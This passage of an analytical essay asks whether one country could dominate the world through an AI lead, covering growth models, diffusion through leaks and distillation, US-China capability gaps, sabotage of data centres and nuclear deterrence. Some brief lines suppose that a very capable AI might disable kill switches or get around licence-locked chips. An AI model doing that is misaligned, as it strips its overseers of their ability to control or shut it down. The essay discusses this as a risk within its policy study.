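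*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) models how a tenfold speed-up in automation would affect 17 regions of the world. In the model, companies automate where labour is expensive and capital is cheap, so the United States adopts the new technology at once and China not until 2046. Investors move their money to the adopting countries, interest rates rise everywhere, and poorer countries can't afford the investment they need to catch up. By 2050, American output is more than 70 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, while world output is almost unchanged.

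The leader in this model gets ahead partly by drawing capital away from the others, without any intelligence explosion. *The Global Transition* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) uses a later version of the model and projects that the United States will produce 25.3 percent of world output in 2100 and China 16.9 percent. Without the faster automation, each would produce between 14 and 15 percent. This suggests that an ordinary lead in adopting AI would leave a country far short of half the world economy, but it can't rule out an intelligence explosion, because AI in the model never improves itself.

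### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

Davidson's equation gives the leader an advantage because it is bigger. Sytsma, in his study for RAND, instead asks when an advantage in AI feeds on itself. He tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower:

- T is how much better the leader's technology is.
- D is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI.
- H is how much more hardware the leader has to run it on.

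He measures the gaps in logarithms, so zero means parity, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Leaving out the temporary head start, and with simpler letters than he uses, the equations are:

change in T = a × T + b × min(D, H)

change in D = c × T − d × D − e × max(D − H, 0)

change in H = m × G − n × H

The first equation describes how the technology gap changes. If a is negative, the follower catches up through copying and its own research. If a is positive, better AI speeds up AI progress and the gap widens by itself, as in an intelligence explosion. The b term represents learning from use. A company that runs more AI gets more experience and data. Hardware limits how much AI the leader can run, so the equation uses the smaller of D and H.

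In the second equation, better technology leads to wider use (c), the follower gradually catches up in using AI (d), and a shortage of hardware holds the leader back (e). In the third, G is the gap in income per person. The leader invests part of its extra income in more hardware (m), while the follower's construction reduces the leader's advantage (n).

When hardware is plentiful, all the gaps eventually close only if a is negative and b × c is smaller than d times the size of a. If a is positive, the gaps grow. A leader could therefore pull away in two ways without an intelligence explosion.

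In the first, which Sytsma calls a development flywheel, wider use improves the technology, which brings still wider use. In one of his examples, a is −0.2, d is 0.2, and b and c are both 0.9. The feedback from use is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the force closing the gap is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the leader pulls away even though its technology leaks to the follower fairly quickly.

The second applies when hardware is scarce. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI, learns from running it and earns more again. If capital adjusts quickly, the gaps grow when b × m is larger than (n − m) × |a|. With m at 0.1 and n at 0.2, the leader in the previous example still pulls away, because 0.09 is larger than 0.02.

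A hardware shortage can also help the follower catch up. In another of Sytsma's examples, with plentiful hardware, the feedback between use and technology is 0.08 and the force closing the gap is about 0.02, so the leader pulls away. With scarce hardware and less reinvestment, the feedback is 0.01 and the closing force is 0.015, so the gap closes. Whether a shortage helps the leader or the follower therefore depends largely on how much of its extra income the leader spends on new hardware.

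### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these letters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In half the runs, capital moved quickly to wherever it was most productive, and in the other half it built up slowly through saving.

| Head start | Capital | Gaps close | Gaps grow, but income gap is under 100-fold after 20 years | Income gap reaches 100-fold within 20 years |
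| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A leader that starts level with the follower has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to open a 100-fold gap in 20 years. A longer head start makes such a gap more likely but hardly affects whether the gaps close, which depends on the feedback loops. In the middle group of runs, the leader is on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years.

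Self-reinforcing technology was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, or 96 percent. Of the other 82, reinvestment in hardware drove 80 and the development flywheel drove 2. The flywheel rarely produces such a gap alone because wider use soon runs into hardware limits. Sytsma reports a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion took only 3 years.

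He also tested what happens if the follower starts to resist once the leader is five times as rich. The strongest policy, "full-stack denial", limits the leader's access to computing power and slows its research and hardware construction. It prevented a 100-fold gap in 92.8 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 11.5 percent of those with one. A milder policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other markets prevented the gap in 19.3 percent of the cases without an explosion and 0.8 percent of those with one. When strong denial began much earlier, it prevented the gap in about a quarter of the explosion cases.

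Denial has a weak effect on explosions partly because of how Sytsma models it. Strong denial lowers a by 0.06, so if a starts at 0.3, it falls to 0.24 and the technology gap still widens by itself. A policy that took away most of the leader's chips might have a much larger effect. The simulations support acting early, but they don't show that denial would fail against an intelligence explosion.

### How much the results depend on the assumptions

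Sytsma draws *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so technology is self-reinforcing from the start in 62.5 percent of the runs. In those runs the gaps can never settle back to zero, even when hardware is scarce. The results in the table depend on this choice of range, so they don't show that domination has a roughly even chance.

About 78 percent of the runs with a positive a reach a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. Anyone who disagrees with the 62.5 percent can therefore substitute another number:

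| Chance that AI technology is self-reinforcing | Chance of a 100-fold gap within 20 years |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's runs) | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

These figures still rely on his ranges for everything else, including the evenly spread values of *a* above zero. He gets the upper limit of 0.5 from estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress. Software currently improves by about 1.4 logarithmic units a year. He assumes that automation makes this four times as fast, which adds three times the current rate. He also assumes that half of the improvement matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress doesn't leak to the follower. Multiplying 1.4 by 3, 0.5 and 0.25 gives about 0.5.

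That calculation describes a gap that widens by 0.5 units every year. In the model, however, the parameter a multiplies the gap, so the two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When it is about 7 times as good, the gap widens twice as fast in the model as in the calculation, and the difference keeps growing. This probably makes the explosion runs too extreme in their later years. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap might become very large and then stop growing.

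Population also matters, because the model measures income per person. If Americans, who are about 4 percent of the world's population, became 100 times as rich as everyone else, the United States would produce about 81 percent of world output. If Israelis became that rich instead, Israel would produce about 11 percent. A small country could therefore have what the model counts as an extreme advantage and still fall well short of producing over half of world output, which is Davidson's condition.

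Some of the model's other simplifications favour the leader and some favour the follower. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that companies can deploy it reliably, which makes a lead in AI matter more. He treats all of an economy's output as a single good, so the leader never runs short of a particular mineral or machine. The model leaves out alliances and wars. Because it has only two blocs, it also leaves out any third country, such as the Netherlands, which could sell its chipmaking machines to both sides or refuse to supply one of them.

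## Whether copying and leaks would close the gap

How far a leader could outgrow everyone else depends heavily on whether others can copy its technology. So far, followers have reproduced most advances in AI within months. During an intelligence explosion, that might be too slow, because a few months could bring as much progress as decades do now.

### Hoarded and public ideas

Kokotajlo based his 2019 argument on a simple model. Several projects look for new ideas and can publish each one or keep it secret. A project can use all the public ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas in total. Suppose a hundred projects each find ten ideas a year, and 99 publish everything while one publishes nothing. After a year the secretive project has 1,000 new ideas and the others have 990. It leads even though it made only 1 percent of the discoveries. If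 projects with more ideas also do faster research, its lead keeps growing.

He thought a leader could keep its secrets for several years. Even if research became ten to a hundred times faster, he expected leaks and successful spying to increase only a little, and investors to stay as patient as before. In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and leaks and sales cut the leader's advantage from a year to six months. He compared those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But if research is ten to a hundred times faster, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the thirty years he considers decisive.

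He later realized he had made a bigger mistake by treating a lead in ideas and a lead in time as the same thing. If everyone gains 10 ideas a year, a project that is 30 ideas ahead is three years ahead. If everyone gains 100 a year, the same project is only about four months ahead, and it would need a lead of 300 ideas to stay three years ahead.

If every project keeps all its ideas secret, a follower three years behind goes through the same stages as the leader and stays three years behind, even as the gap in ideas widens. If most ideas are public, the lead in time shrinks as progress speeds up. Suppose the leader gains 90 public ideas a year and finds 10 of its own, while the follower gains the same 90 and finds 8. The leader's advantage grows by only 2 ideas a year. If it starts 30 ideas ahead, it would need more than 130 years to regain a three-year lead.

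A leader that does a large share of the world's research is in a better position. Kokotajlo guessed that one company with 30 percent of the strategically important research would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. If that company kept 30 of every 100 new ideas secret and the follower had no secrets of its own, each year would add about five months to the company's lead. If the follower had 20 secrets and the other 50 ideas were public, each year would add less than two months.

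One reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on a lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo answered that it might. His own assumptions point that way, because if a thirty-year lead is decisive at 10 ideas a year and a three-year lead is decisive at 100, the threshold is 300 ideas in both cases. With a fixed threshold, faster progress doesn't hurt the leader, but a leader with 30 secret ideas still has only a tenth of what it needs. Counting ideas has a problem too, since 300 extra ideas probably matter much more to a project that has 1,000 than to one that has 100,000. Kokotajlo suggested checking whether, historically, the lead needed for conquest has shortened as fast as invention has sped up, but he had no data.

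### How AI technology spreads

A publication can help rivals even when it leaves out the method. When OpenAI announced its o1 models in September 2024, it included a graph showing that they gave better answers when they used more computing power to reason. Forethought argues that this alone made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and on Epoch AI's capability index it falls between o1-mini and the full o1. Companies can slow this kind of copying by publishing less, as the leading American companies now do. Even a full paper may not be enough to reproduce a method, since GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the paper on Epoch's test method and still rebuilt only part of the method.

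Employees who change jobs take unpublished ideas with them, including what didn't work. California bars most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so those ideas can reach a rival within days. Google DeepMind has reportedly made some staff in Britain wait up to a year, by which time much of what they know is out of date. Fewer people move between the United States and China, but some try to take documents with them. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than two thousand pages about the company's AI systems while he was involved with Chinese start-ups.

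Open-weight models spread fastest, because anyone can download their parameters and run them. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes AI researchers using it in their own work weeks later. A download doesn't include the training data or all the methods. Because the leading American companies keep their best models closed, open releases mostly spread Chinese developers' progress to everyone else, including Americans. Governments could restrict such releases, but they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary American review of new models for cyber risk has so far not covered open ones.

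Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can start as soon as a rival sells access to its model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. To limit distillation, companies can ban suspicious accounts, hide a model's reasoning or restrict who may use it. Distillation also doesn't copy every ability equally well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why a Chinese model did poorly on hacking tests, which is plausible because a developer can learn little from a rival's model on subjects where that model refuses to answer.

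Stealing a finished model's weights would save a follower the entire cost of training it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). At one byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up 2.8 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about six hours over a one-gigabit connection, but would need about a month at one megabyte a second. Since May 2025, Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Little public evidence exists about such thefts in 2025 and 2026, partly because victims may not notice them or want to admit them.

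Hardware is easy to obtain but slow to copy. Forethought considers it unrealistic to stop other countries from getting any chips, phones or robots to take apart. But a finished chip doesn't show how it was made, and China's EUV project has struggled even though it has salvaged ASML parts and former ASML engineers.

### Measured gaps

The leading American laboratories are very close in capability. Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, a record score of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. But eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. OpenAI could hardly have copied Fable 5.2 in that time, so the two companies were probably level before either model came out.

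Mathematics provides a similar example. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. The timing shows that neither company had a long lead on this problem, but not that both found a proof that day, because Anthropic's release may have prompted OpenAI's.

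The gap between the United States and China is larger. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. Much of the evidence for 2026 comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

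Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is nearly the same as the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the open-closed gap at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates it separately, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

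| Follower | Measured by | What they tested | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | General ability | About 8 months |
| Best open models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | General ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | yaroslavvb | General ability | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
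| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

GLM-5.2's results vary mainly because the tests differ. On school-level competition math problems, it scored 98.6 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview scored 80. Easy tests hide a gap because all models score nearly full marks, and developers can train for public tests. This is a good reason to distrust the gap of only 2.7 percent that Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports from Stanford's AI Index.

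A lag in months can also understate how far an open model is behind the current leader, because the lag is usually the time since a closed model first reached the open model's level. If closed models have improved unusually fast since then, the open model has further to go than the lag suggests. For example, Epoch found a lag of four months when the gap was eight points, which would take almost seven months to gain at the index's usual pace.

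Expert guesses vary just as widely. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica thought open models might be only two or three months behind. That same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive estimated that his company led Chinese competitors by 6 to 12 months, though Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate.

### Models that companies hold back

Most of these figures compare released models, and the leader may have better unreleased ones. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in July. If a follower finishes and releases an equally good model in November, the measured gap is four months but the real gap is ten. Followers can hold models back too, but a start-up that needs customers and attention has less reason to wait.

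In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It let only selected organisations use the model, to secure their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. CAISI later tested the model on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41 and GLM-5.2 scored 21. Leaving out Mythos Preview would cut the American lead over GLM-5.2 on this test from 36 points to about 20.

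Restricting access to a model also makes distillation much harder, because few people can collect its outputs. But Anthropic soon had a competitor. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, beat Mythos Preview on another of CAISI's hacking tests. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, both models far exceeded the earlier trend. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards. Governments can also hold back capability. The American government had the Fable and Mythos models withdrawn later in June, although a newer Fable was on sale by November.

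By July, a Chinese model, Kimi K3, could do part of what had made Mythos Preview unusual. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a small company network with no active defenders. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed the same attack in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, well behind the best American models, which reached 28.5. Kimi K3 also never gained the ability to run arbitrary code in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so about 20 times.

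A hidden lead matters most if the company uses the withheld model for its own research, since followers then can't see or copy what is speeding up that research. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests the gap may already be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. The gaps measured since 2025 have stayed within a few months of each other, but they neither confirm nor rule out a widening gap because they come from different tests and mostly leave out unreleased models.

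### Copying during an intelligence explosion

Davidson argues in a Forethought essay that advanced AI would spread know-how around the world by default. An AI that can do unlimited thinking still needs factories, machines, raw materials and people to do manual work, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore make the most money by working with foreign manufacturers. An American system might direct workers in a German factory to build improved robots, which would then build the next generation there. If several American companies competed for the contract, the German manufacturer might even keep most of the profit.

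The American government could ban such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and Chinese competitors might take their place. Davidson therefore thinks preventing diffusion would take a large, coordinated effort. He is least certain about this part of his argument.

Kokotajlo replied that people leak, spy and copy at human speed. If AI sped up a country's progress a hundredfold, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take apart and reproduce its products. Leaks would also become rarer, because AI systems would hold the important secrets instead of employees. Davidson answered that copying should speed up as well, since people copying a technology can use AI and start with more clues than its inventors had. He also thinks theft accounts for little of the spread of technology compared with ordinary sales and publications.

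Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who has the AI. Davidson imagined advanced AI in both countries, while Kokotajlo imagined it in only one, or a much better version in one. The table shows how much this matters if the leader advances at a hundred times normal speed and copying a product would take today's engineers a year.

| Copier's speed, compared with today's engineers | Time to copy | Leader's progress in that time |
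| --- | --- | --- |
| Same | 1 year | 100 normal years |
| 4 times | 3 months | 25 normal years |
| 10 times | 5 weeks | 10 normal years |
| 100 times | Under 4 days | 1 normal year |

A copier with even fairly modest AI would stay within thirty years of the leader, the gap that Kokotajlo considers decisive, provided that the copier could also build what it had copied. Kokotajlo replies that a copier six months behind might have almost no speed-up. In *AI 2027*, when one project is improving its software a hundred times faster than normal, a project six months behind it doesn't yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson accepts that copying would probably be too slow at that pace. Six months is close to the measured gap between the United States and China, so today's gap could be too large for copying to close if an intelligence explosion were that fast.

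Davidson expects followers to get another chance when software improvements eventually slow down and they obtain AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories still took many years, they could catch up during that time. Kokotajlo expects industrial growth to start earlier and go faster, so that the leader already has most of the useful machines by then.

Whether the gap closes also depends on what the leader chooses to sell. If American companies sell their best AI abroad, a German manufacturer can use it to copy American products. A company with a monopoly could refuse to help with such copying and sell only its second-best system. Davidson thinks such a company might outgrow the rest of the world, because it would avoid deals that helped its competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI were close competitors in November 2026, which makes a monopoly look unlikely at present, though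 a government could create one by merging or controlling them.

Factories in Germany might not give Germany much power either. Kokotajlo compares them to the mines and railways that European companies built in their colonies, which mainly benefited the owners. Davidson points out that the German government could tax the factories. That difference matters as long as Germany can enforce its own laws, which colonies could not.

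### The same model with fewer chips

A follower that copied every method would still need chips. At one byte per parameter, one copy of Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 35 H100s. The United States gets 72 percent of new AI compute and China gets about 10 percent, so American companies could run roughly seven copies of such a model for each one in China. They could use the extra copies for research as well as for paying customers.

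Chinese developers partly make up for this with cheaper models. In AISI's tests, a long run of the simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. If the prices reflect the computing power used, the same chips could do nearly twice as much work with GLM-5.2. But anyone can download GLM-5.2, so American companies can get the same savings.

Revenue gives a rough idea of how far use can lag behind quality. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Lower Chinese prices account for some of that difference.

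## How other states could stop a leader from pulling away

If copying the leader doesn't keep other states close enough, they would have to hold it back deliberately. They could withhold supplies, form a coalition, sabotage its data centres, rely on nuclear weapons or negotiate limits. Each option works only if the other states notice the lead, decide to act and succeed before the leader can ignore them.

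### Trading chips for access

In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson proposed a plan for "middle powers", mainly democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He thinks American companies will probably develop superintelligence first, and that the United States might then produce 99 percent of world output. But the United States needs these countries' help to stay ahead of China. Davidson wants them to help and to insist on the best American AI in return, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces.

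Davidson suggests several ways to make that access hard to withdraw. Middle powers could host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in AI companies, and use so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive for the companies. If the United States still refused, they could sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China. He admits that this is far outside what politicians would consider today, but he sees no other alternative to depending on American goodwill.

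China wants partners. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times. Most of those countries are in the Global South and don't make advanced chips, so the Netherlands or Japan would be a far more valuable partner. But Japan and Taiwan rely on American protection against China, and switching sides would strengthen the country they fear most. American officials know this, so they would find a threat to slow deliveries more believable than a threat to switch sides.

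The threats would also take effect at different speeds. Taiwan could stop shipping finished chips at once, while cutting off memory or new EUV machines would take months or longer to have an effect. Software can keep improving on the chips already in American data centres, so withholding supplies is a much better response to a leader building robots and factories than to one whose software is improving very quickly.

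Middle powers might also worry that the United States would break the deal once it had superintelligence and no longer needed them. Davidson suggests putting kill switches on American data centres, an idea he credits to the AI Futures Project, so that allies could destroy them if the United States withdrew access. A related idea is to build the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

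An American government seems very unlikely to agree to this, except perhaps in return for something it badly needed. A hacker or spy who gained control of a switch could also use it, and a very capable AI might disable it. A milder version would use chips that stop working unless several governments regularly renew a licence, but the AI might get around that too.

If the access deal fails, Davidson's fallback is to demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse to attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty. These countries would still fall far behind economically, but their citizens could be rich and free. Davidson doubts that the United States could bind itself this way. It would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one or bomb the computers it runs on, which amounts to handing over military and political power permanently. Other countries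 would also struggle to check that it had done so, a problem Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

He thinks a gradual handover is more realistic, and wants middle powers to start now by asking for transparency about the AI the American government uses. Their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead. He also concedes that alerting them to superintelligence might speed up the race.

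### Whether the others would combine

Many scholars of international relations expect states to "balance" against a rising power, by arming themselves or forming alliances, because it could come to threaten them all. In the 1980s the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states respond to threats more than to power. A strong country seems more threatening if it is nearby, has offensive weapons and appears aggressive. An AI leader that looked friendly and sold useful products might therefore meet little resistance until it was too strong to stop.

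Coalitions against a leading state have a mixed record. European states needed seven coalitions between 1792 and 1815 to defeat France. Prussia stayed out of the war of 1805, then fought Napoleon almost alone the next year and lost. In ancient China, the rivals of the state of Qin formed several alliances against it, and Qin broke them up partly by making separate deals with their members. It then conquered the six other major states one after another between 230 and 221 BC, even though they had centuries of experience in balancing against each other.

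Coalitions fail partly because each member would rather leave the sacrifices to the others. A country can also gain more by joining the leader than by opposing it. AI gives the leader an unusually easy way to reward countries that join, because it can let them use its best models while giving up little, and can withdraw that access later. Segal points out that AI companies could also cut off weaker states in disputes over taxes or regulation. One reader of Davidson's essay asked whether middle powers would stay together or deal with the United States individually. Individual deals seem more likely, because Britain, Taiwan and South Korea have very different things to sell and worry about different enemies.

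A coalition that lost members would have much less time before the leader's economy matched its own. In the earlier example, where only the United States has advanced AI and its economy doubles every year, the United States would take 1.6 years to match the combined output of the rest of the world, but only about three months to match that of China and the euro area.

### Sabotage

A state that couldn't find allies might attack the leader's AI projects by itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that major powers would do this to any rival that seemed about to gain an overwhelming lead. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried state would start with spying and hidden interference in training runs. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data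 centres or their power supply, and finally fire missiles at them. Knowing this, states would hesitate to bid for dominance.

Sabotage doesn't require a coalition, so having many independent states makes it more likely that at least one will act. It also makes mistakes more likely. If five states each had a 20 percent chance of sabotaging a real bid for dominance, the chance that at least one would do so would be 67 percent. If each also had a 5 percent chance of attacking a harmless project, the chance of at least one such attack would be 23 percent.

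Telling the two apart would be difficult. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals may miss important progress if they watch only compute, chips and data centres. Satellites can show that a data centre has grown, but not that the models inside have found a much better training method. Spies might find out. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that security at most AI companies is lax enough for this, but the companies could tighten it.

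States also have to decide what would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds the proposed red lines unclear and hard to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states could draw the line at the point where many AIs develop the next generation without human involvement. They add that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested where that line is.

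Recent progress suggests that even the proposed red line could be blurry. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI does with only high-level supervision rose steeply during 2026, but there is no natural threshold short of 100 percent. A rival would have to choose a lower threshold and then detect from outside when the company had crossed it.

The critics and defenders also disagree about how much warning there would be. David Abecassis argues that automated research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have this taking months to years. The estimates of software progress discussed earlier are closer to Hendrycks and Khoja's view, though they are very uncertain.

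Even a well-timed attack might not do enough damage. The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, has at most about a tenth of American AI compute, so an attacker would have to hit many sites to halve the total. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could spread training over many places or hide it underground. Both would be costly. According to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, an underground data centre would cost several times as much as an ordinary one and take three to five years to build, rather than one to two. A leader in a hurry might therefore forgo these protections and accept the risk of attack.

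How much an attack delays the leader depends on its timing as well as its size. In the earlier example of accelerating software, the leader reaches the physical limits after about 20 months. If sabotage destroyed half of the leader's chips at the start, and the leader never replaced them, progress would take twice as long and rivals would gain 20 months. If the same attack came after the software had doubled four times, five months of progress would remain, so rivals would gain only five months.

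Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage can delay a state's work but can also convince the state to hide that work and try harder. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and was soon enriching more uranium than before. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret weapons programme.

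Attacking a rival's AI programme could also lead to a much larger war. The 2018 American nuclear strategy allowed for a nuclear response to severe non-nuclear attacks, and Wildeford and Delaney think China might accept the risk of American dominance to avoid such a response. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also object that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it destroyed, so the threat gives a determined leader little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the leader would still have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and that a race towards superintelligence would be dangerous with or without their proposal.

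The second point is probably right, since states have strong reasons to spy on and interfere with each other's AI, whatever the practice is called. It is much less clear that this would produce a stable balance. Early, covert interference seems quite likely, but to launch missiles at American or Chinese data centres, a government would have to be more certain about a rival's AI than it is likely to be.

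### Nuclear weapons

A leader that avoided sabotage would still face other countries' nuclear weapons. Countries deter attacks with a "second strike" force, which can survive an attack and then destroy the attacker. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) considers this deterrent central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. If a leader's AI could make a second strike impossible, the leader could threaten any country.

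Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined that possibility in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In a passage quoted by Rodriguez, who interviewed them, they warn that such a state could be "unrivalled in its capabilities to threaten, coerce and dominate its adversaries". 80,000 Hours' *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)* lists the ways it might happen: AI could find and destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons at once, disable the command systems that order their use, or improve missile defence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence, because each of these is extremely difficult and the defender can respond.

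Finding the weapons is difficult because missing even a few would be disastrous. Suppose a country has 200 mobile missile launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average two would survive, and the attacker would have only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. To raise that chance to 90 percent, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 percent per launcher, and nobody could fully test the system beforehand.

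Submarines are even harder to find, because a modern one moving slowly makes little more noise than the sea around it. AI could help by combining weak signals from many sensors. If an underwater drone could detect a submarine up to 5 kilometres away, covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean at once would take about 127,000 drones. That is far more than any current navy could deploy, but an economy that had grown a hundredfold might be able to build them. The defender could also use AI for decoys and deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", which would help weapons stay hidden.

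An attack on command systems might not be enough, because some countries have planned for losing them. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed, and Russia has a system for passing on launch orders if its leaders are dead.

Missile defence has a poor record. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for long-range missiles, and they have hit their targets in slightly more than half of tests. Reasonable confidence of a hit would take about four interceptors per warhead, so 44 are enough for 11 warheads, while China has more than 600. Interceptors also cost more than the decoys that can fool them, although a leader with a vastly larger economy could afford to outspend everyone.

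Nuclear deterrence should survive a modest lead in AI, but this is much less certain if the leader also has far more industry. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large enough lead could make a disarming first strike possible. The danger might begin before such a strike is possible. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that countries afraid of losing their deterrent would take great risks to preserve it. For example, they might prepare to launch as soon as they detected an attack, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

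Even a perfectly secure ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack would prevent only some kinds of domination. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to stop an invasion that would destroy it, but not to stop another country's economy from growing by 50 percent a year, because the war would be suicidal. The Soviet Union had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, but they didn't save its economy or its empire. North Korea has nuclear weapons and nobody has invaded it, but its economy is only about a sixtieth the size of South Korea's.

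A leader could therefore outgrow a nuclear power without provoking it to use its weapons. The leader might buy up foreign companies, dominate trade or claim resources in space, all without attacking anyone. It could then use its larger economy to build drones and interceptors that weaken the other country's nuclear deterrent. Most countries have no nuclear weapons of their own. Germany, Japan and South Korea rely on American ones, which would not protect them against an American bid for dominance.

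### What the United States and China have agreed

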